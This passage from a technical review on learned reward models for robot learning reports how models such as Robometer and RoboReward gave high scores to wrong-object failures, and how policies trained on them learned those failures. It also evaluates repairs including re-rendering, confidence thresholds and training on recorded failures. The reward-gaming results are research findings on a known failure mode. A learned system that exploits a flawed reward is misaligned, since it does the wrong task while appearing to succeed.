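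With a decoy of nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot had used. The rule predicted more wrong stacks only when the decoy was in that position. In that arrangement, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, and training on Robometer's reward raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent. Training with the simulator's success signal eliminated them. When the red cube was in the second position instead, training on Robometer's reward eliminated wrong stacks and raised success to 88 percent. In the third arrangement, the decoy was again in the second position but was sometimes blue. Correct stacks scored higher than wrong ones when averaged over both colors, so the rule predicted no increase in wrong stacks. Training eliminated them, and success reached 84 percent.

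In all nine studies where the researchers trained the whole policy, the rule correctly predicted whether the learned reward would produce more wrong-object failures than the true reward. They made seven of these predictions before training. In the experiments with fixed noise sequences, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 26 settings. Those predictions used a training strength taken from the measured results, so they show which outcomes will become more common but not how far training will go.

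Using the rule as a check before training requires 120 to 512 attempts, which a person can label by watching videos. But someone has to decide in advance which kinds of failure to label. The rule also does not cover behavior that the starting policy never shows, and long training can create new behavior. It therefore works better for wrong-object failures than for failures in unfamiliar states.

### Putting the other drawer back

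One repair based on the same rule is to remove the score a robot earns by moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program copies the final scene, returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, and renders the camera images again. Robometer then scores the new images. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened only the upper one, the new images show both drawers closed.

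This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training then raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 percent and wrong stacks disappeared. On the real arm, the policies trained on this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials.

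Several simpler repairs failed. Rendering the images again without moving anything back left the problem in place. Canceling the reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved also penalized successful attempts that nudged a neighboring drawer. Subtracting each attempt's score under the wrong instruction from its score under the correct one ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Gentler training only slowed the growth.

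Re-rendering requires a simulator and a reliable list of the objects in the task. It would probably also misjudge tasks in which the robot must first move something the instruction leaves out. If the robot moves a box that blocks the drawer, the repaired image would show the box back in its original place.

### Wrong objects during practice on a real robot

RoboReward caused similar problems when a robot practiced in the real world. Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, compared the two models using DSRL, a method that keeps a pretrained policy fixed and learns which noise to feed it. The starting policy succeeded 20 percent of the time. After at most 45 minutes of practice, it reached 85 percent with Robometer and 55 percent with RoboReward. On a task with two stages, it reached 70 percent with Robometer but stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward.

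The researchers found that RoboReward often gave its highest grade when the robot had done something other than the task, such as picking up the wrong object. The program used the grades both as the reward and to decide when to end an attempt. A mistakenly high grade therefore reinforced the mistake and reset the robot before it could do anything better. On the two-stage task, it could also move the program on to the next stage too soon.

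Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, but the gap on the two-stage task is large. On the simpler task, RoboReward's 55 percent was a clear gain over 20 percent, even though the reward reinforced some wrong behavior. The drawer experiments show that Robometer can have the same fault in a scene with two similar objects, so its better result here does not make it safe in general.

### Rewarding only confident progress

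A reward can also withhold credit when its estimate is doubtful. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to compare five-frame video clips, using ordinary videos and no robot data. Training raises the similarity score of clips from the same part of a video and lowers it for clips from other parts, clips from other videos and clips played backward.

For a new task, the method needs one successful demonstration, which a program cuts into overlapping clips. Each clip's progress value comes from its position in the demonstration. As the robot practices, the program finds the clip that best matches the robot's last few frames. It accepts the match only if the similarity passes a threshold, which it sets beforehand by comparing the demonstration with itself. The robot receives a reward of 1 whenever an accepted match has a higher progress value than any before, and 0 otherwise.

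An invented example with a threshold of 0.6 shows the rule at work:

| What the robot does | Progress of best match | Similarity | Accepted progress | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grips the handle | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Pulls the drawer a little | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Lets it slide back | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pulls at the air | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pulls the drawer a little again | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 |

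The robot can't earn anything by hovering or repeating a movement, and pulling at the air earns nothing because its similarity is too low. But the rule never subtracts reward, so a robot that shuts the drawer again keeps what it has earned.

The rule also gives the same reward for every increase, whatever its size. If the demonstration has 100 clips, a robot that passes through every clip earns 100, while one that moves twice as fast and skips every other clip earns 50. Discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces these totals to about 63 and 39, so the slower robot still earns more. In the simulated experiments, every method also received the simulator's success signal, which may have outweighed the advantage of moving slowly.

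The researchers compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. The failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one, whereas with four other models under the same counting rule it earned 82 to 97 percent as much. Without the threshold, the failed attempt earned about 1.9 times as much as the successful one. This shows why the threshold matters, but it is only one pair of attempts.

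The tests on a real two-armed robot are stronger evidence. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials after 90 practice attempts with each reward.

| Task | Before practice | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

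On the handover task, Robometer's dense reward did worse than a success signal alone, so a misleading progress score can be worse than none. RARM had the advantage of a demonstration of each task, whereas Robometer needs only an instruction.

Yang and colleagues say that their method may struggle with cyclic tasks, where the same view recurs at different levels of progress, and with fine details of contact. They did not test it on cases where the robot acts on the wrong object. A robot that opens the upper drawer instead of the correct one may match the demonstration well enough to pass the threshold. The comparison network also trains on clips with randomly shifted colors and crops, which makes it tolerant of changes in lighting and framing but could make it harder to tell a red cube from a nearly red one.

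### The case for recording bad behavior

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models need recordings of robots behaving badly, and that uncertainty estimates can't replace them. Successes alone don't show how often a model will approve a failure. RARM's threshold illustrates their point. It is based entirely on how well one successful demonstration matches itself, so it doesn't show how well a bad attempt would match.

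The researchers tested three reward models (ReWiND, a version of Robo-Dopamine, and GVL with OpenAI's GPT-5) on RoboArena's human-scored recordings of real robots. They added up each model's rewards over an attempt and measured how often the totals put two attempts in the same order as the human scores. Guessing would be right half the time. They did not train a policy.

| Kind of task | Pairs in the right order |
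|---|---|
| Picking up and placing | 72 to 77% |
| Turning objects over, pouring | Low to middle 60s |
| Using tools | 52 to 62% |

The models did worst where the quality of the movement matters most. In one recording, two robot hands had to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the rewards from all three models still rose. In another, a robot spilled nuts outside the plate it was pouring onto, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. Here too the robots appeared to make progress, but they were working on the right object and caused a harmful side effect. Adding up rewards may explain part of the disagreement, because a longer attempt can have a higher total.

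The researchers then put examples of failure in GVL's prompt. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks, such as picking up and pushing objects. On pouring and tool use, accuracy improved by about 10 percent only when the prompt also showed a reward for each moment of a bad attempt. To get these rewards, they asked GVL for ten answers about a pair of attempts and kept one that agreed with the human preference. The examples came from the tasks they were testing, so the gains do not show that a general collection of failures would help with a new task.

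Tian and colleagues answer several objections. One is that large vision-language models have already seen many accidents on the internet. They reply that such videos seldom show a robot's mistakes or how a person would judge them. Another is that the models' real problem is a lack of information, such as touch and force. They reply that people can judge the recordings from video alone. This is a good answer for spills and collisions, but it doesn't show that training a model on more failures would teach it to see what people see.

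The strongest objection is that robot failures are hard to collect. A language model can quickly produce thousands of bad answers, while a robot needs time and may break something. Tian and colleagues therefore ask laboratories to keep the failures they already record and to use simulators to produce more.

### What each defense needs

| Defense | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
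| Keep the robot near the expert's states, as Rank2Reward's classifier does | Demonstrations of the task and retraining during practice | Penalizes shortcuts, and a change of lighting can mislead it |
| Lower the score on the robot's own frames, as PROGRESSOR does | The robot's attempts, without labels | Marks down good attempts along with bad ones |
| Reward only confident progress, as RARM does | One successful demonstration | Wrong objects that match well, and work that the robot undoes |
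| Add a success signal | A sensor, a person or a model to judge each attempt | Mistaken judgments, and bonuses that are too small |
| Train on failures | Recorded failures, with labels or comparisons | Kinds of failure missing from the recordings |
| Render the scene again | A simulator and a list of the task's objects | Failures that don't involve moving another object |

The classifier that keeps a robot near the expert's states could also detect when the robot pulls the wrong drawer. The robot pulls the upper drawer in its own attempts but never in the expert videos, so the classifier can learn the difference during practice. However, this requires expert videos of the same scene, which a general model such as Robometer is meant to make unnecessary.

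A bonus for success works against hovering if it is large enough. The rule from the drawer experiments allows a similar calculation for wrong-object failures. Suppose the reward is Robometer's score plus a bonus for true success. Successes make up 17.2 percent of the first attempts, so a bonus of 1 raises the average reward from 0.32 to 0.49. Wrong-object failures, at 0.61, are still above that average and would become more common at first. The bonus has to exceed about 1.7 before they fall below the average.

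Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 attempts with outcome labels from the simulator, then multiplied its estimate of success by Robometer's score. Training with this product as the reward raised success from 23 to 39 percent for the policy that had already been trained with learned rewards, compared with 31 percent using Robometer's score alone. They report that training on the classifier alone raised success without increasing wrong-object failures.

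If a vision-language model supplies the success signal, its errors become errors in the reward. To reduce them, Gumbsch and colleagues start from 3 to 10 demonstrations and cut each one off at every possible point to get many examples of an unfinished task. A second model then rewrites the first model's instruction up to 100 times, keeping changes that reduce false reports of success. Missed successes count for only a hundredth as much, so an instruction that makes the model always answer "no" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. To avoid ending up with such an instruction, they run the search several times and keep the best result. They report better policies than with other prompted models in their simulated tasks. But every cut-off demonstration shows the right object, so these examples can teach a model to wait for the end of a task but not to reject the wrong drawer.

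Some direct evidence from policy learning suggests that training a reward model on failures helps. When Liang and colleagues compared versions of Robometer on two simulated tasks, robots learned fastest with the version whose training data included failed recordings. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' controlled test of Event2Reward.

However, the kind of failure used in training matters. Robometer is trained partly on videos paired with instructions for different tasks. In half of these pairs, the video and instruction come from the same dataset, so that the model can't rely on differences between datasets. But a video of a robot pouring is easy to reject when the instruction is to open a drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene. Their nearly red decoy suggests that the two objects should sometimes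 look almost alike.
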